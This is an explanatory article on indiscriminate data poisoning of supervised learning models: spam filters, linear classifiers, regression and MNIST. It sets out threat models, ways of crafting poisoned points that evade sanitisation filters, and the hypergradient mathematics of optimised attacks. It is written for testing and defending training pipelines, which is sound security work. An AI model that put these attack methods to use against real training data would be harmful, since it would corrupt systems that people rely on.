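# Indiscriminate data poisoning of supervised learning: testing each stage of the training pipeline against a worst-case attacker

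## What indiscriminate poisoning is and where it enters the training pipeline

Indiscriminate data poisoning is an attack in which someone corrupts part of a machine learning model's training data so that the model makes more errors across ordinary inputs. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) also calls this an "untargeted attack" or "availability attack". Many systems train on material from outsiders (email, web pages, sensor readings, malware samples), so anyone who can add records to that material has some influence over the model without having to break into anything.

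### Supervised learning and its losses

In supervised learning, an algorithm fits a model to labeled examples. Each example pairs features $x$, a list of numbers describing the input, with a label $y$, the right answer. For a spam filter, the features might record which words occur in a message, and the label is either spam or ham (legitimate mail). The task is called classification when the model predicts a category and regression when it predicts a number, such as a price or a drug dose. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products to get a score $s = \theta^\top x$, and predicts the category from the sign of $s$. The weights $\theta$ are the model's parameters.

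Training means choosing $\theta$ so that a loss is small on average over the training data, where the loss on one example is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Three losses come up again and again in work on poisoning. With $y = +1$ for spam and $y = -1$ for ham, they are:

- hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - ys)$, which support vector machines minimise: zero once the score is on the right side by a margin of 1, and a straight line upwards otherwise;
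- logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-ys})$, which logistic regression minimises: a smooth relative of the hinge that never quite reaches zero;
- mean squared error, the average of $(s - y)^2$, the usual choice for regression, where $y$ can be any number.

None of these losses has an upper bound. A spam message with score $2$ has a hinge loss of 0 and a logistic loss of about 0.13. With score $-2$ the losses are 3 and about 2.13, and with score $-100$ they are 101 and about 100. Training minimises the average loss, so one example with a very large loss can outweigh dozens with small ones.

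Most training procedures add a penalty on large parameters, called regularisation. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, write the whole objective as

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the parameters closer to zero and makes the model less responsive to any single example. $\lambda$ is a hyperparameter, a setting that someone has to choose outside ordinary training. (Minimising the objective over $\lambda$ as well would just give $\lambda = 0$.) Practitioners therefore split their data. The training set determines $\theta$, the validation set serves to compare models with different hyperparameters, and the test set stays out of both choices so that it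 gives a fair estimate of the error on new inputs. For a classifier, test error is the share of test examples with a wrong prediction.

### A spam filter's data, stage by stage

The dataset that Nelson, Barreno and colleagues used in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) is a good one to follow through the pipeline. They attacked a local copy of SpamBayes, an open-source filter, and imagined an organisation that trains it on everyone's incoming mail and retrains it every week or so.

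An attacker can poison a spam filter's training data at the collection stage by sending email to the victim, whose incoming messages become part of the training set. Nelson and colleagues let the attacker write message bodies but not headers, and they assumed that the victim correctly labels every attack message as spam. The messages still do harm because each contains an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words, or 90,000 common words from Usenet discussion groups, so the filter learns to associate the vocabulary of legitimate email with spam.

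The poisoning fraction is the share of the training data that the attacker controls, and papers calculate it in two ways. Nelson and colleagues divide the amount of poisoned data by the total, so 101 attack messages added to 10,000 clean ones make 1%, while Koh and colleagues divide by the clean data alone. The two figures barely differ at 1%, but an attacker who controls half of the total has a fraction of 50% by the first method and 100% by the second. Counting messages can also understate how much of the text comes from the attacker. At 2% of the total, the dictionary messages contained about seven times as many words as the entire clean dataset.

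Data sanitisation removes suspicious points before the model is trained. A typical filter gives every point an anomaly score, such as its distance from the average of its class, and discards the few per cent with the highest scores. This is vulnerable because the defender has to fit the filter on clean and poisoned points mixed together. For example, a filter might score each point by the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour. An attacker who puts six identical points in an otherwise empty region gives each of them five neighbours at distance zero. They all score zero, the lowest possible, so the filter keeps them and discards its fixed share entirely from the clean points. Koh and colleagues exploit this kind of clustering.

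Nelson and colleagues tried a different filter, which trains small models with and without each new message and rejects the message if it lowers accuracy on 50 validation messages too much. In a preliminary test, the filter caught every dictionary message and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. This is encouraging, but the attack's designers had not planned for the filter, so the result is much weaker evidence than success against an attacker who had.

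**Choice of hyperparameters.** SpamBayes gives each message a score between 0 and 1, and by default classifies it as ham (legitimate mail) up to 0.15, spam above 0.9 and "unsure" in between. As a defence, Nelson and colleagues set these thresholds, which are hyperparameters, from the data, training the filter on half of the messages and choosing the thresholds on the other half. The filter then never classified ham as spam under the dictionary attack. But with only 1% of the inbox under the attacker's control, the poisoned data shifted the thresholds so that the filter classified almost all spam as "unsure".

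The same thing happens to a penalty weight, as a toy regression shows. Suppose a model predicts the same number $\theta$ of daily spam messages for every inbox, and three clean records all have the value 2. With squared error and no penalty, training returns $\theta = 2$. The attacker adds a record with the value 6, which raises the average to 3, and training with penalty weight $\lambda$ now returns $\theta = 6/(2+\lambda)$. A defender who compares values of $\lambda$ on a trusted set (a small dataset that the defender knows to be clean) picks $\lambda = 1$, which restores $\theta = 2$. A defender whose validation data contain the same one-in-four mixture picks $\lambda = 0$ and is left with $\theta = 3$. The repair also depends on luck, because a penalty can only pull $\theta$ towards zero. If the false record had been 0, training without a penalty would have returned 1.5, and no penalty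 could have helped.

The first half of this pattern appears in real classifiers. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) used a trusted set to choose the penalty weight and found that the chosen weight rose with the number of poisoned points.

**Training.** SpamBayes gets its parameters by counting words, without minimising a loss, which makes the effect of poisoning easy to compute. Before smoothing, the spam score of a word $w$ is

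$$P_S(w) = \frac{a_w}{a_w + b_w},$$

where $a_w$ is the share of spam messages that contain $w$ and $b_w$ is the share of ham messages that do. Start with 5,000 messages of each kind. A word that occurs in 500 ham messages and 20 spam messages scores $20/520 \approx 0.04$. After 101 dictionary messages it scores about 0.19, which is still low. Now take a rarer word, say a colleague's surname, that occurs in 10 ham messages and no spam. Its score goes from 0 to about 0.91. So the attack does most of its work on words that the clean data say little about.

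**Testing.** The test messages stay clean because the goal is to measure the error on ordinary mail. If the test set were poisoned too, the measured error could be low even when the error on ordinary mail was very high. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, the Usenet version of the attack made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of ham.

These effects compound. A poisoned point that survives the filter may already have caused it to remove a useful clean point, and can then shift both the penalty weight and the parameters learned with that weight.

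### Targeted poisoning, backdoors and evasion

Targeted poisoning also corrupts training data, but to cause errors on particular inputs. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who sends a client spam containing a rival's company name, products and staff names, so that the rival's bid will land in the client's spam folder. In their experiment, adding 300 such messages to a 5,000-message inbox changed the classification of 60% of 20 target messages, even though the attacker had guessed only 30% of the words in each target. The filter that had caught every dictionary message could not distinguish these from ordinary spam, because they affect a future message and their effect may not appear in the validation data.

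A backdoor attack makes a model misclassify inputs that contain a trigger. The attacker adds a pattern to some training examples, labels them with a chosen class, and later adds the same pattern to any input they want the model to assign to that class. The attacker needs access to test inputs as well as training data, as *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) points out.

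Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared a backdoor attack with an indiscriminate attack on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. The indiscriminate attack gave random wrong labels to some of the 8,000 training images. The backdoor attack put a white 3-by-3-pixel square in the corner of some images and relabelled them as class 0. For logistic regression on MNIST with 20% of the training set poisoned, the wrong labels cut test accuracy from 90.1% to 83.0%. The backdoor left accuracy at 89.8%, but the model classified 98.8% of test images with the square as class 0. Across all models, datasets and poisoning fractions, the backdoor succeeded on 96.7% to 100% of images with the square.

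In the same experiment, random forests, which combine many decision trees, lost less than one percentage point to the wrong labels. This result is not enough to call them robust, because random label flips are among the least sophisticated indiscriminate attacks, and a model that withstands them may still do badly against optimised poison points.

An evasion attack doesn't change the training data. For example, a spammer might pad an advertisement with common words to get it past a filter that has already been trained. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a practitioners' guide based on a Japan AI Safety Institute document, lists evasion and data poisoning as separate attacks.

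Indiscriminate poisoning can be a threat even though its effect is visible in test accuracy. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, notes that a customer who outsources training to a dishonest contractor can check the model's accuracy and refuse delivery. An organisation that trains on data it has collected itself, however, has no clean model for comparison and may attribute a mediocre result to a hard problem. The visible failure can also be the attacker's goal. In the scenario of Nelson and colleagues, the victim grows tired of losing legitimate mail, switches the spam filter off, and then receives all the spam.

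### From malicious errors to optimised attacks

The theory predates the attacks. In 1985 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant extended his model of learning from examples to cover arbitrary errors, and Kearns and Li developed the idea in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, first presented in 1988. In their model, each training example has a fixed probability of coming from an adversary who has unlimited computing power and knows both the true answer and the internal state of the learning algorithm. They proved limits on the error rate that any algorithm can tolerate. Random label noise, in which each label flips independently with some probability below one half, is far less harmful. Theorists are still refining the comparison between kinds of noise. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) examines whether an adversary gains anything by choosing which examples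 to corrupt, rather than having them selected at random as in Kearns and Li's model.

Practical attacks came from computer security in the 2000s. In 2006, researchers published poisoning attacks on systems that generate signatures for internet worms, and the SpamBayes experiments followed two years later. Each of these attacks exploited the quirks of one application. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) turned the search for a damaging point into an optimisation problem. In its example runs, a single optimised point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%.

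Most later work studied one stage of the pipeline at a time, which can overstate or understate the damage an attacker can do. Biggio and colleagues, and many who built on their work, fixed the regularisation setting in advance. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that this makes algorithms look more fragile than they are, because a defender with a trusted set would have adjusted the setting in response. Ignoring sanitisation also overstates the damage. None of the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters in their experiments. But when they designed attacks to evade those filters, poisoned data equal to 3% of the clean data raised an email spam classifier's test error from 3% to 24%. Testing the filters only with the older attacks would have made them look much safer than they were.

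The literature also deals mostly with classification, especially of images, as Cinà and colleagues acknowledge. *Indiscriminate data poisoning against supervised learning*, Carnerero Cano's 2024 doctoral thesis at Imperial College London, objects to both habits. It treats sanitisation, hyperparameter learning and training as parts of one system, and extends the analysis to regression because safety-critical systems use regression models too.

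For someone who has to assess a particular pipeline, the problem comes down to one expression. Write $\mathcal{D}_c$ for the clean training data, $\mathcal{D}_p$ for the poisoned points, and $\hat\theta(\mathcal{D}_c \cup \mathcal{D}_p)$ for the parameters that come out after filtering, hyperparameter selection and training on the mixture. The task is to find

$$\max_{\mathcal{D}_p} \; L_{\text{test}}\big(\hat\theta(\mathcal{D}_c \cup \mathcal{D}_p)\big),$$

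the largest error on clean test data that an attacker with stated powers can cause.

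## Stating the attacker's powers: goal, knowledge, budget and permitted data

The largest error an attacker can cause depends on what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Security researchers call these assumptions a threat model. The tester has to settle the threat model first, because two careful tests of the same pipeline can give very different figures if their threat models differ. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) describes the attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, and later work on optimised poisoning has largely kept this scheme.

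### The goal: any error or a particular one

In an error-generic attack, the attacker accepts any wrong prediction, while in an error-specific attack they want a particular one, such as the digit 8 being classified as a 3. In classification, the distinction matters only when there are three or more classes, because with two there is only one way to get an input wrong. It also matters in regression, where an attacker may want the model to overestimate.

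The attacker measures success on clean data $\mathcal{D}_{\text{val}}$. The error-generic attacker maximises the loss $L(\hat\theta; \mathcal{D}_{\text{val}})$. The error-specific attacker makes a copy $\mathcal{D}'_{\text{val}}$, changes its labels to those the attacker wants the model to predict, and minimises $L(\hat\theta; \mathcal{D}'_{\text{val}})$.

Muñoz-González and colleagues tried error-generic and error-specific attacks on logistic regression with 1,000 MNIST training images. In the error-generic attack, 60 poisoning points almost doubled the overall error. In the error-specific attack, 40 poisoning points raised the error on 8s from about 20% to about 50% and had little effect on most other digits. Since 8s are about a tenth of all digits, this adds only about three percentage points to the overall error.

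The error-generic goal suits a general test because the tester doesn't have to guess which errors the attacker wants to cause. But this test can miss a serious problem if one kind of error is far more harmful than the others (an overdose is usually worse than a slightly low dose). An error-specific test is then worth running as well.

### Knowledge, and who moves first

An attacker may know the training data, the features, the learning algorithm with its loss, and the trained parameters. An attacker with perfect knowledge knows all of these and any defence. Anything less is limited knowledge, and Muñoz-González and colleagues describe two cases of it. An attacker with substitute data knows the algorithm but has to collect examples similar to the training data. An attacker with a substitute model knows the data, perhaps because they are public, but has to guess the algorithm. A substitute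 model is also useful to an attacker who knows the algorithm but can't compute a good attack on it.

Koh and colleagues describe poisoning as a game with a fixed order of moves. The attacker sees the clean data and commits to a set of poisoned points. The defender then receives the combined data, filters it and trains on what remains. Although the defender moves second, an attacker with perfect knowledge can run the defender's procedure in advance.

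This changes which points are worth adding. In the toy regression on spam counts, suppose the attacker can add any record between 0 and 6. Adding a 6 does the most damage when there is no penalty, but a penalty weight chosen on a trusted set undoes that damage. An attacker who knows about the trusted set therefore adds a 0, which lowers the prediction from 2 to 1.5, and no penalty can correct this. A tester who reused the attack on the undefended model would measure an error of 0, although the worst case for the defended pipeline is an error of 0.5.

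Koh and colleagues assume the attacker knows the clean training data, the training procedure and even the test set. They accept that a real attacker may lack some of this information, but follow a principle called security by design, under which a defender should want the system to hold up even if the attacker has all of it. This is a reasonable default for testing, since datasets are often public and a defender can't undo a leak.

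Access to the test set may look like cheating. But an attacker who wants a fake-news classifier to approve everything from one web domain has chosen the test inputs, and so knows them when the defender does not. An indiscriminate attacker has no such list and only needs data from the same distribution. If this attacker optimises against the actual test set, the damage can look larger than it would on fresh data, just as a model looks better on the data that someone fitted it to. Muñoz-González and colleagues avoid this by giving the attacker a validation set and measuring the error on separate test data, as do Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*

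In their 2023 work on hyperparameters, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also let the attacker see the defender's trusted validation set. Without regularisation, the attack did more damage on MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) when this set was larger, because the poisoned points overfitted it less.

### Control over labels, features or both

Some attackers control only labels. PDFRate, an online malware detector that Muñoz-González and colleagues described in 2017, let users confirm or reject its verdict on a file, so a malicious user could submit wrong labels. Others control only features, such as a spammer who writes a message that the victim then labels. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) considers the more general case, in which the attacker controls both.

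A regression small enough to check by hand shows how much this matters. The model predicts $y = \theta x$, and three clean records all have $x = 1$ and $y = 1$. Least squares gives $\theta = \sum xy / \sum x^2 = 1$. The attacker adds one record, with $x$ between 0 and 3 and $y$ between $-1$ and 3:

- with control of the label only ($x = 1$), choosing $y = -1$ gives $\theta = (3-1)/(3+1) = 0.5$;
- with control of the feature only ($y = 1$), choosing $x = 3$ gives $\theta = (3+3)/(3+9) = 0.5$;
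- with control of both, choosing $x = 3$ and $y = -1$ gives $\theta = (3-3)/(3+9) = 0$.

In this example, controlling both the features and the labels doubles the damage, because a large feature value gives the false label more leverage. However, an attack does not always make full use of the powers it is given. The 2023 attack by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues allows control of both, but the algorithm flips the labels at the start and then optimises only the features.

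### Adding points, replacing points and counting them

An attacker can add points when collection is open, such as when anyone can send another email. An attacker who compromises a sensor can instead replace true readings with false ones. Replacing points is more powerful than adding the same number because it also removes clean data. If four clean records have the value 2, adding a 6 raises their average to 2.8, while replacing one of them with a 6 raises it to 3.

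Let $n$ be the number of clean points before the attack and $n_p$ the number of poisoned ones. Koh and colleagues report $\epsilon = n_p/n$. The 2026 regression paper uses $\alpha = n_p/(n + n_p)$, the share of the total. When the attacker adds points, the two are related by

$$\alpha = \frac{\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}, \qquad \epsilon = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

When the attacker replaces points, the total stays at $n$, so the poisoned share of the total is $n_p/n$ and only $n - n_p$ clean points remain. The table reports five experiments on the same two scales.

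| Experiment | Poisoned points | Relative to remaining clean data | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | 3 added per 100 clean | 3% | 2.9% |
| Muñoz-González and colleagues, error-generic | 60 added to 1,000 | 6% | 5.7% |
| Demontis and colleagues | 125 added to 500 | 25% | 20% |
| Khan and Abusager | 1,600 of 8,000 relabelled | 25% | 20% |
| Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, 2023 | 1,750 of 5,000 replaced | 54% | 35% |

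Adding 1,750 points to 5,000 would also be "35%" by Koh and colleagues' method, but the added points would make up 26% of the combined set. To make up 35% of that set, the attacker would need to add about 2,690 points.

The natural limit for the attacker's budget in these tests is half of the combined training set. An attacker who can add as many points as there are clean ones can copy every clean example with the opposite label, which leaves no information in the data about which label is right. Below that limit, it is better to report the error at several poisoning fractions than at one, since a pipeline that performs well at 1% may still fail at 10%.

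### The feasible set

The fraction limits how many points the attacker controls, and the feasible set limits what each point can be. Without a feasible set, limiting the fraction may do little to limit the attacker's effect. In the spam-count example, a record of 100 messages a day moves the average of the four records to 26.5, and a larger number moves it further.

Poisoned points must at least have valid values. MNIST pixels lie between 0 and 1 after scaling, and word counts have to be whole numbers. If the pipeline has a filter, an attack designed to get past it has a smaller feasible set, which excludes the points the filter would remove. Koh and colleagues consider only automated filters, reasoning that there is too much data for people to inspect. Their poisoned points may therefore look odd to a human expert, and a pipeline with human review calls for a narrower feasible set.

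The size of the set of permitted points helps to explain why the same poisoning fraction does great damage to one dataset and little to another. In the 2023 doctoral thesis *On the Limits of Data Poisoning Attacks*, Suya found that some datasets were highly vulnerable at low fractions while others resisted the best known attacks without any defence. Suya proved for theoretical distributions that even the best possible attack can fail when the classes are far apart, each class varies little, and the set of permitted points is small. These factors also correlated with the damage on benchmark datasets. Setting the permitted ranges too wide may therefore lead a tester to report damage that no valid record could cause, while setting them too narrow may make a fragile pipeline look safe.

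### Do attackers need perfect knowledge?

These tests can be criticized for assuming that the attacker knows more than any real attacker would. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues call their own assumptions "unrealistic in most cases" but defend them as necessary for worst-case analysis. Early papers often did not show how much their assumptions mattered. According to a comparison in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018), work on poisoning SVMs assumed that the attacker knew the model and every feature, and did not test what happened when the attacker knew less.

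One way to test whether an attacker needs to know the learning algorithm is to optimise poisoned points against a substitute model, then train the real one on them. If the points still do damage, the attack transfers. Muñoz-González and colleagues did this with spam and ransomware data, using 100 training examples and up to 20 poisoned points. Points made for one linear classifier did about as much damage to another. They did less to a small neural network, though its error still rose noticeably. Points made for the neural network had much less effect on the linear models. The attacker knew the real training data throughout, so the experiment tests only the effect of not knowing the algorithm.

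Demontis and colleagues explain why some attacks transfer better than others. Suppose the attacker can move a poisoned point by a small distance $r$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the real model's validation loss with respect to that point, meaning the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and let $\hat g$ be the same gradient for the substitute. The attacker moves the point along $\hat g$, and the real model's loss rises by approximately

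$$r\,\frac{\hat g^\top g}{\|\hat g\|} = r\,\|g\|\cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. Perfect knowledge makes the angle zero. At 60 degrees, the attacker gets half of the possible increase. The length of $g$ depends only on the real model, and stronger regularisation tends to shorten it.

In the experiments on telling 8s from 9s, the best substitutes were generally regularised about as strongly as the real model. Random forests were quite robust to the transferred points. So were neural networks when the substitute was a strongly regularised linear model, possibly because a flexible model can fit a few outliers without changing its other predictions.

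Some of the transferred attacks did more damage than the attack with perfect knowledge. Extra knowledge can't lower the best result an attacker could achieve, but the search for poisoned points can get stuck on a weaker one, and using a smoother substitute model sometimes leads to a better solution. A perfect-knowledge attack is therefore only the best attack that one search found, so a tester should try substitute models even when the real one is available.

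There is no reliable rule for choosing the substitute. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, points made for logistic regression or a simple neural network did much less to other models, but points made for a convolutional network (a type common in image recognition) worked on every model tested. This is hard to reconcile with the weak transfer from neural networks to linear models found in 2017. Cinà and colleagues describe work in which attackers optimised against several models at once to improve transfer. Not knowing the model usually weakens the attack, but it would be unwise to count on that as a defence.

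### How much of the data could an attacker control?

The objection to large poisoning fractions is stronger. Koh and colleagues poison at most 3% of the data because real attackers may control only a little of it. In federated learning, where many devices jointly train a model while keeping their data local, an attacker who wanted to control 20% of a million phones would have to compromise or imitate 200,000 of them.

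*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Carlini and colleagues showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large image datasets scraped from the web, by buying expired domains that the datasets pointed to. In a dataset of 400 million images, that is 40,000 images. This share is worrying for targeted attacks, the subject of *SAGE*, but it is weak evidence about indiscriminate ones. An attacker who controlled 0.01% of the records in the spam-count example would need false records of about 10,000 messages a day to move the average from 2 to 3, and any sensible range check would reject them.

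Sensor networks may be different. In the 2026 regression paper, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that industrial equipment often comes from a few suppliers, so many devices share the same vulnerability. An attacker who can compromise one can compromise the rest with little extra effort. The attacker may then do better to poison many points slightly, because small changes are harder to detect. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish how often such attacks happen. The range of poisoning fractions to test depends on how the data arrive. A fraction far beyond an attacker's reach in a web-scale dataset could be realistic for a factory with 50 identical sensors.

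### What an attacker achieves without optimisation

An attacker who changes labels at random is at the opposite extreme from one with perfect knowledge. Khan and Abusager recently measured the effect of this attack and report the following test accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset and model | Clean | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05 | 87.65 | 85.90 | 83.00 |
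| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00 | 81.25 | 80.45 | 79.05 |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75 | 94.20 | 94.40 | 94.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95 | 81.05 | 79.75 | 77.95 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65 | 71.50 | 70.05 | 70.65 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55 | 83.85 | 83.95 | 84.35 |

The linear models lose between 5 and 7 percentage points of accuracy when 20% of the labels are flipped. Small differences in the table mean little, since the experiment used one random seed and 2,000 test images. At an accuracy near 80%, the standard error from the test sample alone is about 0.9 points. Sampling error may be why the SVM on Fashion-MNIST does slightly better with 20% of labels flipped than with 10%.

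Random flips are inefficient because their effects partly cancel out. With ten classes and 20% of labels flipped, about 80% of the images of a given digit keep the right label, and each of the nine wrong labels gets only about 2%. An optimised attack chooses points whose effects add up. In a small test with three digits, 1,000 training images and 10 poisoned points, Muñoz-González and colleagues raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3% with optimised points, but only to 2.1% with random flips.

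Random label flips are still a useful baseline. They need no knowledge of the model, so almost anyone who controls the labels could do the same damage. They also help to check the optimiser. If an elaborate attack does no better than random flips, the search may have failed, so its result is poor evidence that the model is robust.

### From the worst case to likely harm

A worst-case figure describes the damage if an attacker has the stated powers and uses them well, but not how likely that is. Koh and colleagues' attack raised a spam classifier's error by 21 percentage points. If an operator thought there was a 1% chance of such an attack in a given year, the expected increase would be 0.21 points. That 1% would have to come from evidence about attackers, because experiments on the classifier cannot measure it.

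An attacker with less knowledge or control can't do more damage than the worst-case attacker with the same goal. But a search for attacks gives only a lower bound on the worst-case damage, so a low figure is reassuring only if the search was good or a certificate limits the damage from above. A high figure needs less caution, because the search found an attack that does that much damage. How urgently the operator should respond depends on the powers that attack required. An error that appears only when the attacker has perfect knowledge and controls 35% of the data is less pressing than one that random labels on 5% of the data can cause.

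## Testing the training step on linear models

The simplest pipeline to attack has no filter and a fixed penalty weight, so the poisoned data goes straight into training. Linear models are a good first test because they are quick to retrain and their usual losses are convex, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. If an attack on a linear model does little damage, the cause is therefore the dataset or the attack, not an unlucky training run.

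### The attack as a bilevel problem

Write $J$ for the training objective (the loss plus any penalty), $L$ for the loss on clean validation data and $\mathcal{F}$ for the feasible set. The attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\mathcal{D}_p \subseteq \mathcal{F}} \; L(\hat\theta; \mathcal{D}_{\text{val}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} J(\theta; \mathcal{D}_c \cup \mathcal{D}_p).$$

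This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation whose objective depends on the solution of another optimisation. The inner problem is ordinary training, and the outer problem is the attacker's search for poisoned points. The attacker can only find out how much damage a set of points does by training on it.

The attacker maximises a loss rather than the error rate because the error rate changes in jumps. Moving one poisoned point slightly usually changes no predictions, so the attacker can't use the error rate to tell which way to move the point. On a small artificial dataset, Biggio and colleagues computed both quantities for every position of a poisoned point and found that the hinge loss was a good proxy for the error rate.

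Three data points are enough to show the whole calculation. Fitting $y = wx$ to $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(3,3)$ by least squares, without a penalty, gives $w = \sum xy / \sum x^2 = 14/14 = 1$, which fits perfectly. The clean points also serve as validation data, so $L = \tfrac12\sum(wx-y)^2 = 7(w-1)^2$. If the attacker adds $(3,-3)$, training returns $w = (14-9)/(14+9) = 5/23 \approx 0.22$, and $L$ rises from 0 to 4.29.

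With one feature, the attacker can easily check whether moving the point would improve the attack by retraining at a few nearby positions. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so testing a small change to each would take 784 training runs for a single step. The hypergradient gives the same information from one trained model. It is the derivative of $L$ with respect to the poisoned point, accounting for how the point changes the trained model.

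### Deriving the hypergradient

Let $x_p$ be the features of one poisoned point and hold its label $y_p$ fixed. At the trained parameters the gradient of the training objective is zero:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\hat\theta, x_p) = 0.$$

If the attacker moves $x_p$ a little, retraining shifts $\hat\theta$ so that the gradient is zero again. By the implicit function theorem, $\hat\theta$ moves smoothly with $x_p$ as long as the Hessian $H = \nabla^2_\theta J$, the matrix of second derivatives, is invertible. (With a convex loss, a squared penalty on all the parameters guarantees this.) Differentiating the condition with respect to $x_p$ gives

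$$\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial\theta\,\partial x_p} + H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{dx_p} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{dx_p} = -H^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial\theta\,\partial x_p},$$

and the chain rule then gives the hypergradient:

$$\frac{dL}{dx_p} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial\theta\,\partial x_p}\right)^{\!\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L.$$

Here $\nabla_\theta L$ is the direction of parameter change that increases $L$ fastest, $H^{-1}$ accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrain the parameters, and the mixed derivative measures how the poisoned point's training gradient changes as the point moves.

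In the example, take $J$ as half the sum of squared errors over all four points. The stationarity condition is $14w - 14 + x_p(wx_p - y_p) = 0$. Hence $H = 14 + x_p^2 = 23$, the mixed derivative is $2wx_p - y_p \approx 4.30$, and

$$\frac{dw}{dx_p} = \frac{y_p - 2wx_p}{23} \approx -0.19.$$

Since $\nabla_w L = 14(w-1) \approx -10.96$, the hypergradient is about $(-10.96)(-0.19) \approx 2.05$. It is positive, so the attacker increases $x_p$. At $x_p = 4$, the slope $w$ is 0.07 and the loss is 6.10. The loss has risen by 1.81 instead of 2.05 because the hypergradient changes as $x_p$ increases. The loss peaks at 9.11 near $x_p = 10.6$ and then falls, since a line through the origin needs only a shallow slope to pass close to a point that far out.

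The full attack repeats four operations: train the model, compute the hypergradient, move the point a small distance along it, and project the point back into the feasible set if it has left. If the largest valid feature value is 3, the projection returns the point to $(3,-3)$ every time. To optimise several points, Muñoz-González and colleagues move one at a time, holding the others fixed, and make repeated passes over all the points.

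### What the calculation costs

For a model with $p$ parameters, $H$ has $p^2$ entries and inverting it takes time proportional to $p^3$. Ten-class logistic regression on MNIST has 7,850 parameters, so $H$ has about 62 million entries. A computer can invert a matrix of this size once, but the attack requires an inversion at every step. For a small image network with 450,000 parameters, just storing $H$ would take about 1.6 terabytes.

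The conjugate gradient method avoids building $H$. It solves $Hv = \nabla_\theta L$ for the vector $v$ by successive approximation, and the attacker then multiplies $v$ by the mixed derivative. The solver only ever needs products of $H$ with some vector $z$, and two ordinary gradients are enough to approximate one:

$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla_\theta J(\hat\theta + hz) - \nabla_\theta J(\hat\theta)}{h} \quad\text{for small } h.$$

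Memory now grows with $p$ instead of $p^2$, and the same $v$ works for every poisoned point. But the derivation assumes the gradient is exactly zero at $\hat\theta$, and Muñoz-González and colleagues warn that the hypergradient can be too imprecise if training stops early.

Reverse-mode differentiation does not need that assumption. It treats training as $K$ steps of gradient descent, $\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\nabla_\theta J(\theta_k)$, and applies the chain rule to them from last to first. Start with $a = \nabla_\theta L(\theta_K)$ and $d = 0$. Then, for each $k$ from $K-1$ down to 0, update

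$$d \leftarrow d - \eta\left(\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial\theta\,\partial x_p}\right)^{\!\top}\! a, \qquad a \leftarrow a - \eta H a,$$

with both second derivatives evaluated at $\theta_k$. At the end, $d$ is the derivative of the validation loss after $K$ steps of training. The time is proportional to $K$. Storing all the intermediate parameters would take a lot of memory, so Muñoz-González and colleagues reconstruct them during the backward pass by running the training updates in reverse. They also cut training short, to 100 steps for logistic regression on spam and malware and 60 on MNIST.

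Stopping the backward pass early loses more of the hypergradient in directions of low curvature. Suppose the model in the example has already converged and $\eta = 0.02$. The curvature is 23, so one backward step recovers 46% of the hypergradient and five recover 95%. In a direction with curvature 1, five steps would recover only about 10%. A poisoned point can move the parameters furthest in low-curvature directions, so an attack with too small a $K$ can miss the most effective poisoned points.

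### Local optima, and two sets of experiments

Training a linear model is a convex problem, but the attacker's search over poisoned points is not. With the label fixed at $-3$ and $x_p$ limited to the range from $-5$ to $5$, a search that starts at 3 ends at 5 with a loss of 7.36. One that starts at $-4$ ends at $-5$ with a loss of 0.46, and one that starts at $-2$ stops near $-1.3$ with a loss of 0.14. These searches differ only in their starting point, yet the measured damage varies by a factor of about fifty. A search that starts from a copy of the clean point $(3,3)$ doesn't move, because adding the copy leaves $w$ at 1, where $\nabla_w L$ is zero.

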